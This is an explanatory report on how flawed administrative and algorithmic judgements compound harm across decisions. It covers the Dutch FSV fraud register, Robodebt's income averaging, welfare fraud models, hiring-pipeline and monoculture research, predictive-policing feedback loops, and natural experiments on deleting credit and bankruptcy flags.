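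When an employee added a new entry, the software displayed how many times the person already appeared in the register. According to an internal assessment, one report meant nothing, but two could be a reason to investigate. Two baseless tips about the same person could therefore seem to confirm each other. An employee who dealt with tips about small businesses said that nine times out of ten staff did not believe a tip like "my neighbour has a big car", but recorded it anyway.

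The directorates for personal tax and small businesses did not normally record the results of their investigations in the register, so people often remained under suspicion there after an investigation had cleared them. Users could hide an entry but not permanently delete it, and they hid entries about 4,000 times in more than six years. For many people, the office could no longer establish why they were in the register.

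Most people did not know they were listed. When a tip led the office to question someone, it might write only that "our information" suggested undeclared income. Asking to see their own file would not have revealed the entry either, so a person could answer every question correctly without learning that there was a label to dispute.

### What a listing did later

The tax office hired the accounting and consulting firm PwC to study how the register had affected people. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021) examined 480 entries and scaled up the results to the 114,978 people whom the personal-tax directorate had listed between 2014 and 2019. It estimated that about 60,100 of these people had a tax return corrected after an investigation and nearly 55,000 did not. PwC's companion study, *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), used 450 cases to describe 9,084 people whom the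 benefits directorate had listed.

The table gives PwC's main findings about later decisions. The groups may overlap.

| Listed by | Later decision | People affected (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tax | Refusal of debt relief, though staff had not found intent or gross negligence | 3,900 |
| Personal tax | Refusal of relief for a different debt, built up in later years | 4,800 |
| Personal tax | Intensive checks that continued after the office accepted a return | 7,400 |
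| Personal tax | A new entry in the register that went back to an earlier entry | 5,600 |
| Benefits | Refusal of a payment plan or debt settlement | 1,000 |

Most of the refusals involved a code, "1x1", which 40% of the people in the personal-tax group had. The code meant that the debt collection department should pass a case to a special team because fraud was possible. Some collectors took it as proof of fraud, which could disqualify a person from debt relief. In the benefits group, anyone without a personal payment plan had to repay within 24 months, whatever they could afford, so a family that owed €12,000 would have had to pay €500 a month.

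About 5,000 people in the personal-tax group had asked for relief after an investigation, and PwC thought that 3,900 refusals among them were too many to be a coincidence. It could not show that the code caused each refusal, and it accepted that other reasons may have contributed. Comparing these people with others who had similar debts but no code would give a firmer estimate of the code's effect.

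The prolonged checks resulted from a separate supervision code, which people received through the same selection process that put them in the register. The code normally lasted six years. Staff were supposed to remove it after accepting a return without corrections, but often didn't. People with the code had to answer extra questions and wait longer for their tax assessments. PwC could not rule out that some of the 7,400 had given the office a new reason to check them.

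The register seems to have had little influence on the tax returns that led to the entries. PwC found that the internal explanation for a correction referred to the register for under 1% of the people in the personal-tax group. The largest effects came after an entry left the directorate that had made it. In the personal-tax directorate, a tick beside "fraud" meant that someone was looking into a return, but in the benefits directorate it could mean that the person had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. More than 4,200 employees in different directorates could read the same entries.

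Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that three models used a person's presence in the register as a sign of risk in business tax returns, and that officials also used the register in 2013 when they first loaded data into the benefits risk model. An unverified suspicion could thus raise a later score, creating a feedback loop if that score led to a new entry. PwC traced repeated entries but observed no direct effect of the repetition on the people concerned.

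Some information also reached other organisations. A government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes 262 e-mails in which staff had noted an entry in the subject line, including one reply to a local council. The tax office, the Belastingdienst, found that e-mails had disclosed information involving 510 people, but that this had not affected how the recipients treated those people (*Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling*, 2024). It could not be certain that it had found every disclosure.

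### The model, the officials and the law

In the childcare affair, the risk model helped determine which applications staff examined. It used nationality, so it could select some families for a check partly because they were not Dutch. It did not classify mistakes as fraud or refuse anyone a payment plan.

Staff in the benefits directorate looked up applicants' nationalities when they searched for organised fraud. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this practice discriminatory. The register held more than the risk model's results. Benefits staff selected by hand which reports of possible fraud to enter. In the personal-tax directorate, automated selection accounted for 58% of the people listed, but it relied on decision rules.

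The benefits system paid parents in advance and checked their claims later, so an error could become a large debt before anyone noticed it. Until 2019, the tax office and the highest administrative court also interpreted the law to mean that parents could lose a whole year's benefit if they could not prove they had paid their share of the childcare costs. From 2011, politicians put more pressure on the directorate to fight fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

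If the law had required parents to repay only what they had received in error, the same model would have done far less financial damage. That does not excuse its use of nationality, because even a check that finds nothing burdens the family. To estimate how many checks were due to nationality, an investigator would need to rerun the model on the original applications without that input and see which families it still selected.

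The data protection authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the childcare applicants' nationality data, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. Its article *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022) reports a further fine of €3.7 million over the register.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme inferred how much a person had earned in a particular fortnight. That is much easier to check than whether someone meant to commit fraud, which is hard to establish from a file.

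Robodebt is the common name for a programme that reclaimed supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It ran from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. The method at fault was a fixed rule rather than a learned model, so it could be understood without probing a neural network.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Robodebt scheme divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights and compared this average with the income they had reported while on benefits. It then calculated a debt from the difference, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

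In a hypothetical case, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, a total of $26,000. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Under simplified rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| While she was on benefits | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
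|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The annual total of $26,000 is correct, and so is everything she reported. The whole debt comes from the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight.

For someone with steady pay, the averages would match actual earnings and the rule would do no harm. When pay varies, the errors can cancel out. If a person on benefits all year alternates between earning $200 and $600 a fortnight, the benefit falls by $50 one fortnight and $250 the next. Using the average of $400 reduces it by $150 each time, which gives the same total. The errors do not cancel when someone is on benefits for only part of the year, or earns so much in some fortnights that no benefit is due.

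Many people on benefits work irregular hours. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed government data for the official inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for them. It is particularly unsuitable for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. A student who works all summer and studies for the rest of the year could easily appear to have a regular job. Similarly, if a benefits office averaged the pay of a nurse with irregular agency shifts, she would appear to have a steady income that she never had.

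Unlike a personality score, this inference had a ground truth, since payslips or an employer's records could show what someone had earned and when. But the scheme pursued overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a demand in 2016 might need payslips that were five years old. Anyone who had thrown them away could have trouble disproving the estimate that the rule used in place of evidence.

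Outsiders understood the flaw long before the inquiry. Whiteford warned about it in 2017, though he could hardly believe that the government was calculating debts this way. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages. Being able to see and check the inference did not protect people while officials refused to change course.

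The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry with the power to demand evidence, later established what had happened inside government. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not follow the legal rules for calculating income.

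### Welfare models opened to outsiders

A learned fraud model is harder to inspect than Robodebt's calculation, which anyone can redo by hand. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used freedom of information laws to get the code, training data and finished model behind a welfare risk score in the Dutch city of Rotterdam. The city had used the score from 2017 to 2021 to choose people to investigate. *Rotterdam Risk Score* reports that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

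In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet investigated a system that the Social Insurance Agency had used since at least 2013. The system disproportionately flagged people born abroad, on low incomes or without a degree, according to National Technology News' *Amnesty urges Swedish authorities to stop use of discriminatory AI system*. British campaigners obtained the government's fairness tests of a model that scores almost a million requests for Universal Credit advances each year. The tests revealed consistent, statistically significant bias, according to the campaigners' account in Computer Weekly.

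To tell whether a model's flags are less accurate for one group than another, investigators need to know what the checks on flagged people found. A difference in how often the model flags each group is not enough. One Danish model looks for people who still claim benefits after moving abroad, and it uses nationality as one of its inputs. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty's finding that 90% of the cases opened because of this model turned out not to involve fraud.

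That figure, like the accuracy of the data brokers' labels, is hard to judge without knowing how often random selection would have been right. Whatever that rate is, nine out of ten people the model selected for investigation had not committed fraud, and they would have good reason to object if the suspicion stayed on file.

Amsterdam tried to find such problems in its Smart Check model before putting it into full use. The model was meant to identify welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city listed it in a public register of algorithms, explaining that it had learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information about each application. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes how a council of citizens concerned with work and welfare advised on the model's design and use.

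The city found bias in its early tests and revised the model. According to its register entry, the revised model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth, and was better than staff at recognising applications worth investigating. The model had not yet completed its pilot at that point. If the historical data covered only applications that staff had chosen to investigate, they could not show how many problems staff had missed among the rest.

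The city then tried the model on real applications, and the results were worse. According to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. Officials also concluded from the pilot that the model was not effective enough. In response to a records request, the city gave Lighthouse Reports, the newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The three outlets published their investigation in 2025.

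Amsterdam tested one design on its own applicants, so the pilot does not prove that every welfare model would fail in the same way. A model that treats groups equally on old cases may stop doing so when the mix of applicants changes. But the city had agreed in advance to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its residents, and it could still drop the model without undoing years of decisions.

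## Mathematical models of how errors compound across decisions

The combined effect of several decisions that rest on the same wrong inference is hard to measure, because researchers seldom have records that follow one person from decision to decision. They have mostly used mathematical models instead, and have recently begun to test these models on hiring software. The models can show which assumptions lead errors to compound, but not whether a particular employer or police force meets those assumptions.

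### Passing every stage

Suppose an employer uses a résumé screen, a test and an interview. At each stage it wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified applicants from one group and 20% from another. Assume that the errors are independent, so that an applicant who passes one stage is no more likely to pass the next, and that nobody reviews the rejections. The shares of qualified applicants who get through all three stages are

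0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The gap between the groups was 10 percentage points at the first stage and is almost 22 points at the end.

The compounding depends largely on the three stages making errors independently. If all three relied on the same score, they would reject the same people, so the second and third stages would reject nobody new. With wrongful rejection rates of 10% and 20% per stage, 90% and 80% of the people who should pass would then get through. If errors were independent but reviewers caught half of the wrongful rejections at each stage, 85.7% and 72.9% would get through.

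Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, work out when unequal treatment multiplies like this. They start from equal opportunity, a standard under which qualified people from both groups have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose the first stage accepts qualified minority applicants at least 1 + ε times as often as qualified majority applicants, and the second stage does so by a factor of 1 + δ. Then the whole process favours them by a factor of at least

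(1 + ε)(1 + δ)

In their example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs, and both groups are equally qualified. If the employer makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview, it interviews 5 of them and hires 0.5 on average. If it interviews both groups at the same rate and applies the same preference when hiring instead, it interviews 2 minority applicants and still hires 0.5 on average.

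The proof requires both stages to be fair to people who would do the job well. Many employers would fail to meet this condition, because a résumé screen usually selects for good résumés. Suppose each group has 100 people who would do the job well. In one group 90 of them have a polished résumé, and in the other only 60 do, because fewer had anyone to advise them. The screen passes every polished résumé, and the employer then hires half of the good candidates it interviews from each group. Each stage treats the groups equally by its own standard, yet 45 people from the first group get jobs and only 30 from the second. A fair interview can't correct this, because the interviewer never meets the good candidates whom the screen rejected.

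In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) reach a harsher result for a different standard, which requires that similar people have similar chances. For example, a company might divide all candidates into teams, hire one team at random, and later decide on promotions. If it hired one particular team, it promotes everyone on it. Otherwise it promotes nobody. Every candidate had the same chance of a job, and everyone on the hired team is treated the same, so an auditor who checked each stage separately would pass both. But of two equally good candidates on different teams, one can be certain of promotion if hired while the other has no chance of it.

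A company could do something like this with good intentions. It might always put minority recruits on a team with a more qualified majority colleague who can mentor them, and then promote each team's best performer.

An audit of the whole process can also miss the problem if it averages over people who never got a job. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 10% chance of a job offer. Once hired, Alice has an 80% chance of promotion and Bob has 20%. Their overall chances of promotion are 8% and 2%, a gap of only 6 percentage points, but the gap after hiring is 60 points. To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues show how to design the first stage so that similar people face similar mixes of colleagues. The designer has to know how much the later scores may depend on a person's colleagues, but not the exact formula. If the later scores don't depend on colleagues, the difficulty disappears.

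### Needing only one acceptance

The arithmetic is very different when an applicant needs just one of several employers to say yes. Suppose each of five employers wrongly refuses 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five refuse the same qualified person is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rely on one score, the probability is 0.2. The average qualified applicant gets one wrongful refusal in either case, but with a shared score all the refusals fall on the same fifth of people.

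Correlated errors therefore help an applicant who has to pass every stage and hurt one who needs only one acceptance. In the second case, even one employer with a different source of information greatly reduces the chance of being refused everywhere. If the fifth employer judges applicants independently, with the same 20% error rate, the probability of five refusals falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

Heavy reliance on one algorithm, which researchers call monoculture, can also harm employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes a model in which two firms each hire one person, using either their own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate common algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though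 the two firms would hire better people in total if both used recruiters.

To see why, suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with either method. The expected total quality of the two hires is then

both use the algorithm: R + (R after an algorithm)

both use recruiters: R + (R after a recruiter)

where R is the quality of a recruiter's choice from the full pool, and the terms in brackets are the quality of a recruiter's choice after the other firm has hired. The second total is higher, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. A slightly better algorithm would tip both firms toward using it and still leave the total lower. The proof also requires a second opinion to be worth having. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either must on average be better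 than the second choice.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when every firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of advice. This bound holds for any number of firms, provided that each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A score that marks down qualified members of one group could break that condition, and without it the loss in value has no fixed limit.

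### Whether more people go without a job

The calculation with five employers assumes that each employer hires everyone it thinks is qualified, so employers who judge independently fill more jobs than they would with a shared score. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that the number of jobs doesn't normally depend on how employers rank people. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people miss out whether or not employers share a score.

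Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate is left without a job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and the candidate is left without a job in 12. The risk is one third in both cases. They also argue that a monoculture isn't generally more likely to shut out a whole racial group, and that discrimination may be easier to find when there is only one algorithm to examine.

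This objection is strong for hiring but weaker for lending, because a lender may be able to approve everyone who clears its cutoff. It also rests on counting people in a single round. If the same score is used again the following year, the people rejected the first time may be rejected again, whereas separate rankings would spread the rejections across more people.

### Tests on hiring models

In 2022, Bommasani and others proposed that systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, would tend to fail the same people. In 2023, Toups and others analyzed deployed machine learning and also found such uniform outcomes. More recent work tests the idea on hiring.

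Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. They also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so buying a better model from a different company may not provide much of an independent check.

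When each simulated firm had only one job to fill and the firms shared a model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. But sending more applications helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, and only about twice as likely when all of them used the same model.

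*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, the later part of training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. The study counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen about 1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

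Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, so it may partly reflect improvement in the models' ability to identify the weaker candidate. That improvement can't explain the difference by age, because when the researchers changed only names and graduation dates, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for candidates who appeared to be 45 or older and 14.5% for those who appeared to be 35 or younger.

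*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records of 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers. Pymetrics screens applicants with online games, and its models turn the results into a recommendation for each position. The company stores the results and reuses them if the person applies for another position within 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers.

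Ten percent of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each application had failed independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got none. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using the rejection rates of the positions people had applied to. They found that more people were rejected from every position than independence predicts, however many positions they applied to. They also reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, but there the assumption of independent decisions predicted the results well.

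This doesn't prove that the software misjudged anyone. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and a person unsuited to one job may well be unsuited to a similar one. But some of the software's other models would probably have recommended the rejected applicants. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52.

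Pooling the same data across positions can hide a problem. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap.

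### Decisions that produce their own evidence

A decision can also shape the data that people later use to judge it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one police officer. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

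1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its colour decides where the officer goes.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, someone adds a ball of that colour to the urn.

If the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of patrols that go to A eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Early luck determines where the officer patrols, and the officer never gets evidence from the other neighbourhood that would correct the record.

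If the crime rates differ, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% rate in neighbourhood A and an 11% rate in neighbourhood B. When the urn is evenly split, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, it supplies 54.8% of the new ones, and its share keeps growing.

This convergence can take a very long time, though. If one ignores chance and starts with one ball of each colour, B needs about 31 billion recorded crimes before it has 90% of the balls. For neighbourhoods as similar as these, early chance matters far more than the eventual drift towards B. The drift is faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gradually removed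 old balls. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district alone, which should have received 56.7% of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer goes. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the paper's formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. But if people in one neighbourhood are less willing to call the police, the reports will introduce a separate error.

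The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose changes the third step. After the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the crime enters the urn only if that ball has the other colour. Suppose 90% of the balls are red. The officer goes to A nine days in ten, but a crime found there has only a 10% chance of entering the urn. A crime found in B has a 90% chance. The probabilities of adding a ball are

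A: 0.9 × (crime rate in A) × 0.1 = 0.09 × (crime rate in A)

B: 0.1 × (crime rate in B) × 0.9 = 0.09 × (crime rate in B)

The new balls now reflect crime rates rather than patrols. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial policing program, in this way. In simulations, its predictions then fluctuated around the correct rates. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more often in A than in B, the filter can't detect the difference.

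Three risk models drew on the Dutch FSV register, and this kind of reuse could feed a loop in which earlier errors affect later decisions. In lending, selective labels can keep such a loop going because a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. Approving a small random sample of these applicants would provide such records, but some of them would default.

### When errors fade

The number of errors can fall over time, even when offices copy them from one another. Suppose 1,000 people have a false fraud flag, and a yearly review removes 30% of the false flags that remain. After five years, 168 people still have one. Now suppose that 40% of the people cleared in each review soon get the flag back because another office had copied it. After five years, 371 people have a false flag. Copying slows the decline, but the number stays at 1,000 only if every removed flag comes back.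 It grows only if people who never had a false flag also get one.

The model of a stored label therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nobody corrects errors. For a person who applies to many places, or a neighbourhood that attracts too many patrols, the lack of a second source of information probably matters more. Independence between errors increases the harm across successive stages but reduces it across separate employers. None of these models shows how quickly a false flag loses its effect in practice. Economists have tried to measure this by studying people whose records were deleted under a rule.

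### Accurate data from an unjust past

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that reusing data can be objectionable even when the data are accurate. If an injustice left someone with a disadvantage, and a later decision-maker uses that disadvantage as a reason to treat the person worse, the decision compounds the injustice. Hellman regards this as a reason against the decision, but other reasons may outweigh it.

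Suppose a landlord illegally evicts a tenant because of her race. The cost of moving makes her miss several loan payments, and a year later another lender turns her down. The missed payments are real and may correctly predict that she will default again. An accuracy audit would find no fault with the lender's decision, even though it extends the harm caused by the eviction.

One can object that the lender did nothing unjust and has no special duty to make up for what the landlord did. A loan she can't repay might also leave her worse off, and other borrowers would bear part of the cost. On this view, the landlord or the state owes her compensation, and the lender should consider only whether she can pay. This is a good argument against making a loan she can't afford, but it is much less convincing when the organisation making the later decision also caused the earlier injustice. For example,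 a tax office might refuse someone a payment plan because of a suspicion it recorded and never checked.

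## Natural experiments on how long a recorded judgement affects a person

People with bad credit records are more likely to be out of work, but that doesn't prove the record keeps them out of work. Losing a job can make someone miss payments, and an illness can cause both. To isolate the effect of the record, a researcher needs people who did the same thing but whose files show it for different lengths of time. Nobody would assign bad records at random, so economists look for natural experiments, in which a rule or an administrative accident approximates random assignment.

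### Separating a mark from the conduct behind it

Suppose a credit bureau deletes a mark from one group's files this year and leaves the same mark on another group's files. In the first group, the share of people with a job rises from 80% to 84%. In the second, it rises from 78% to 81%, because people gradually recover from whatever put them in debt. The estimated effect of the deletion is

(84 − 80) − (81 − 78) = 1 percentage point

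This method is called difference-in-differences. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the deletion they would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the deletion.

Regression discontinuity relies on a cutoff instead. A school system might label students "high risk" if their predicted chance of graduating is below 80%. Students at 79% and 81% are almost alike, but only those at 79% get the label, so a jump in results at the cutoff is probably due to the label. The estimate is of little use for judging how the label affects a student at 30%.

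### A computer upgrade in Sweden

When someone in Sweden defaults on a debt, a flag appears at the top of their credit report. Employers and other companies that plan to sign a contract with the person can look it up. The law allows the flag to stay for three years. Until October 2003, the credit bureau deleted old defaults only once a year, on 31 December, so a person who defaulted in February kept the flag for almost four years. After a computer upgrade, the bureau deleted each default exactly three years after it happened.

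In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) used this change to measure the effect on employment. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 had a visible flag for nearly three years and eight months, until the bureau cleared its backlog. Someone who defaulted in February 2001 had one for three years. Both had defaulted before the government announced the change, so neither could have planned around it. For people who defaulted late in the year, the change made little or no difference. The estimate therefore compares four groups:

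effect = (change for early 2001 defaulters − change for late 2001 defaulters) − (change for early 2000 defaulters − change for late 2000 defaulters)

The sample was 15,232 people who had borrowed from a pawnbroker. Their incomes were about half the national average, and only 43% were in work throughout the year. Removing the flag an average of about six months earlier raised that share by 2.8 percentage points in the year of deletion. Each month of earlier removal raised the chance of earning any wages that year by about half a percentage point.

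By the following year, neither group had a flag. The share earning any wages was still about 3 percentage points higher in the group that had lost the flag early, although the effect on full-year work was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The extra months with a flag may therefore have kept some people out of work even after it was gone.

The effect appeared mainly among people with 11 or fewer years of schooling and in areas with low unemployment. Bos and colleagues detected no effect on people who had barely worked in the previous three years.

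Bos and colleagues think that employers rejected people because of the flag and that lenders refused them money they needed to look for work. After deletion, self-employment fell by 1 percentage point and spouses' incomes did not detectably rise. If lack of credit were the whole explanation, one might expect deletion to help people start businesses and to help their spouses earn more. However, the test on spouses was too imprecise to be strong evidence, and the researchers could not observe why any particular employer turned someone down.

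### Bankruptcy flags in the United States

American credit bureaus keep some bankruptcy flags longer than others. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, people give up their unprotected assets and the court cancels most of their debts. The bureaus must delete a Chapter 7 flag after ten years. Under Chapter 13, people repay part of what they owe over three to five years, and the bureaus choose to delete the flag after seven.

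*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) compared the two groups around the seven-year point, when only the Chapter 13 flags disappeared. The study used about 300,000 credit files and, separately, the tax records of about 3.5 million people. The table shows the main estimates from a 2019 version.

| Outcome | Before deletion | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score, immediately | 594 | +9 |
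| Total credit card limit, after three years | $2,784 | +$1,328 |
| Credit card balance, after three years | $1,819 | +$781 |
| Has a mortgage, in the first year | 41.0% | +2.0 points |
| Has a job with an employer, after three years | 87.5% | −0.2 points |

Lenders responded strongly, but employers hardly responded. The study's estimates rule out an employment gain of more than about 0.4 percentage points and an earnings gain of more than 0.4%.

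Deleting the mark raised the credit score by an average of 9.4 points in the first year but 2.2 points in the third, while the gain in credit limits kept growing. A lender that raises someone's limit when their score improves may not lower it again when the improvement fades. If so, a mark can continue to affect lending after most of its effect on the score has faded.

The effect on mortgages appeared only among people who lost their flags between 2008 and 2011, after the financial crisis had made lenders stricter. Before the crisis, lenders often gave mortgages to people with bad records, so deleting the flag made little difference.

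### Whether the flag predicted anything about work

To find out why employers reacted so little, Dobbie and colleagues studied people with what they call hidden flags, which are flags the bureau has recently deleted. A new lender or employer can no longer see the flag on the credit report, but the researchers still know it was there.

People with a hidden bankruptcy flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than people with similar credit scores who had never gone bankrupt. The comparison group's rate was 19.3%. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points, which roughly doubled the risk. But among people who had just started a job, the chance of still having that job three years later differed by less than 1 point between those with and without a hidden flag, and the chance of having any job was almost the same.

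This test avoids much of the selective-labels problem, because employers couldn't see the flag and so couldn't use it to decide whom to hire. An auditor could test an inferred attribute in the same way, by hiding it from decision-makers for a while and checking whether it predicts later outcomes. The main weakness is the measure of job performance. A person can keep a job without doing it well, and the test would not detect theft, which is one reason employers give for checking credit.

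### A small movement into formal jobs

Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole (2016), in *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Employment, Earnings and Entrepreneurship*, found that removing a bankruptcy flag from a person's credit file had a small effect on employment. They linked credit files to employment records in 11 states and followed about 220,000 people who had been bankrupt, comparing those whose flags had been removed with those whose flags would be removed later.

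After deletion, the share of people in formal jobs (those covered by unemployment insurance) rose by about 0.5 percentage points when counting jobs that paid at least $1,000 a year, and by about 0.3 points when counting only those that paid at least $5,000. The unadjusted share barely changed, from 78.7% the year before deletion to 78.6% the year after, so the result depends on how the researchers adjusted for age and general trends.

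Herkenhoff and colleagues found larger differences in the kinds of jobs people got. People who moved into a formal job after their flag was deleted earned about $1,800 a year more than those who had made the same move two years before deletion. They were also 1.5 percentage points more likely to work for a company with at least 1,000 employees. Large American companies check credit more often than small ones do, which fits the idea that the flag had been keeping people out. Better access to credit could also have let people search for longer and find better jobs, but the new job-holders had not borrowed more. Herkenhoff and colleagues call their evidence on credit checks suggestive because they could not see which employers had checked credit.

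### Why Sweden and the United States differ

| | Mark | People studied | Change in employment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bos and colleagues | Default, about three years old | 15,232 | +2.8 |
| Dobbie and colleagues | Bankruptcy, seven years old | About 3.5 million | −0.2 |
| Herkenhoff and colleagues | Bankruptcy, usually seven or ten years old | About 220,000 | +0.3 to +0.5 |

The two American results are close. The lower estimate from Herkenhoff and colleagues falls within Dobbie's margin of error, and the higher one is just outside it. In a later version of their study, *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Self-Employment and Entrepreneurship* (2021), Herkenhoff and colleagues argue that Dobbie's method tends to miss effects because it infers the date of deletion from court filings. That could explain the small gap between the American studies, but probably not the gap with Sweden.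 Wrong dates would have to hide the effect for about six in seven people to reduce a true effect of 2.8 points to 0.4. In the credit files, where Dobbie and colleagues could see the actual dates, nearly all the flags disappeared on schedule.

In a 2017 version of their study, Dobbie and colleagues calculated that deletion increased borrowing by about $267 a year in the United States, compared with $236 in Sweden, so a weaker effect on credit doesn't explain the gap either.

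They suggest that a flag is a worse sign in Sweden because it is rarer. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, 20.8% of American households were late on debt payments, while fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and fewer than 1% on other loans. The surveys may not have asked the same questions, but the difference is very large. An American employer who rejected everyone with money trouble would lose many good applicants.

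How much else employers know about an applicant probably matters too. Among American employers that check credit, only 2% do so at the first screening and 58% wait until they have made an offer, according to a survey that Dobbie and colleagues cite. By then they have usually seen a résumé and met the applicant. Employers might understate their use of credit reports, so these answers need some caution. But the Swedish results also suggest that other information matters, because the flag did most harm to people with little schooling, who have fewer other ways to show an employer that they would be good at a job.

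Given that pattern, the results may also differ because the studies covered different people. Bos and colleagues studied poor people with weak ties to the job market, while most of the Americans already had jobs. Dobbie and colleagues looked for larger effects in 384 groups defined by gender, race, age and state, and found little beyond what chance would produce. But they did not divide people by schooling, so an effect as large as the Swedish one among the least educated Americans could have been hidden in the averages.

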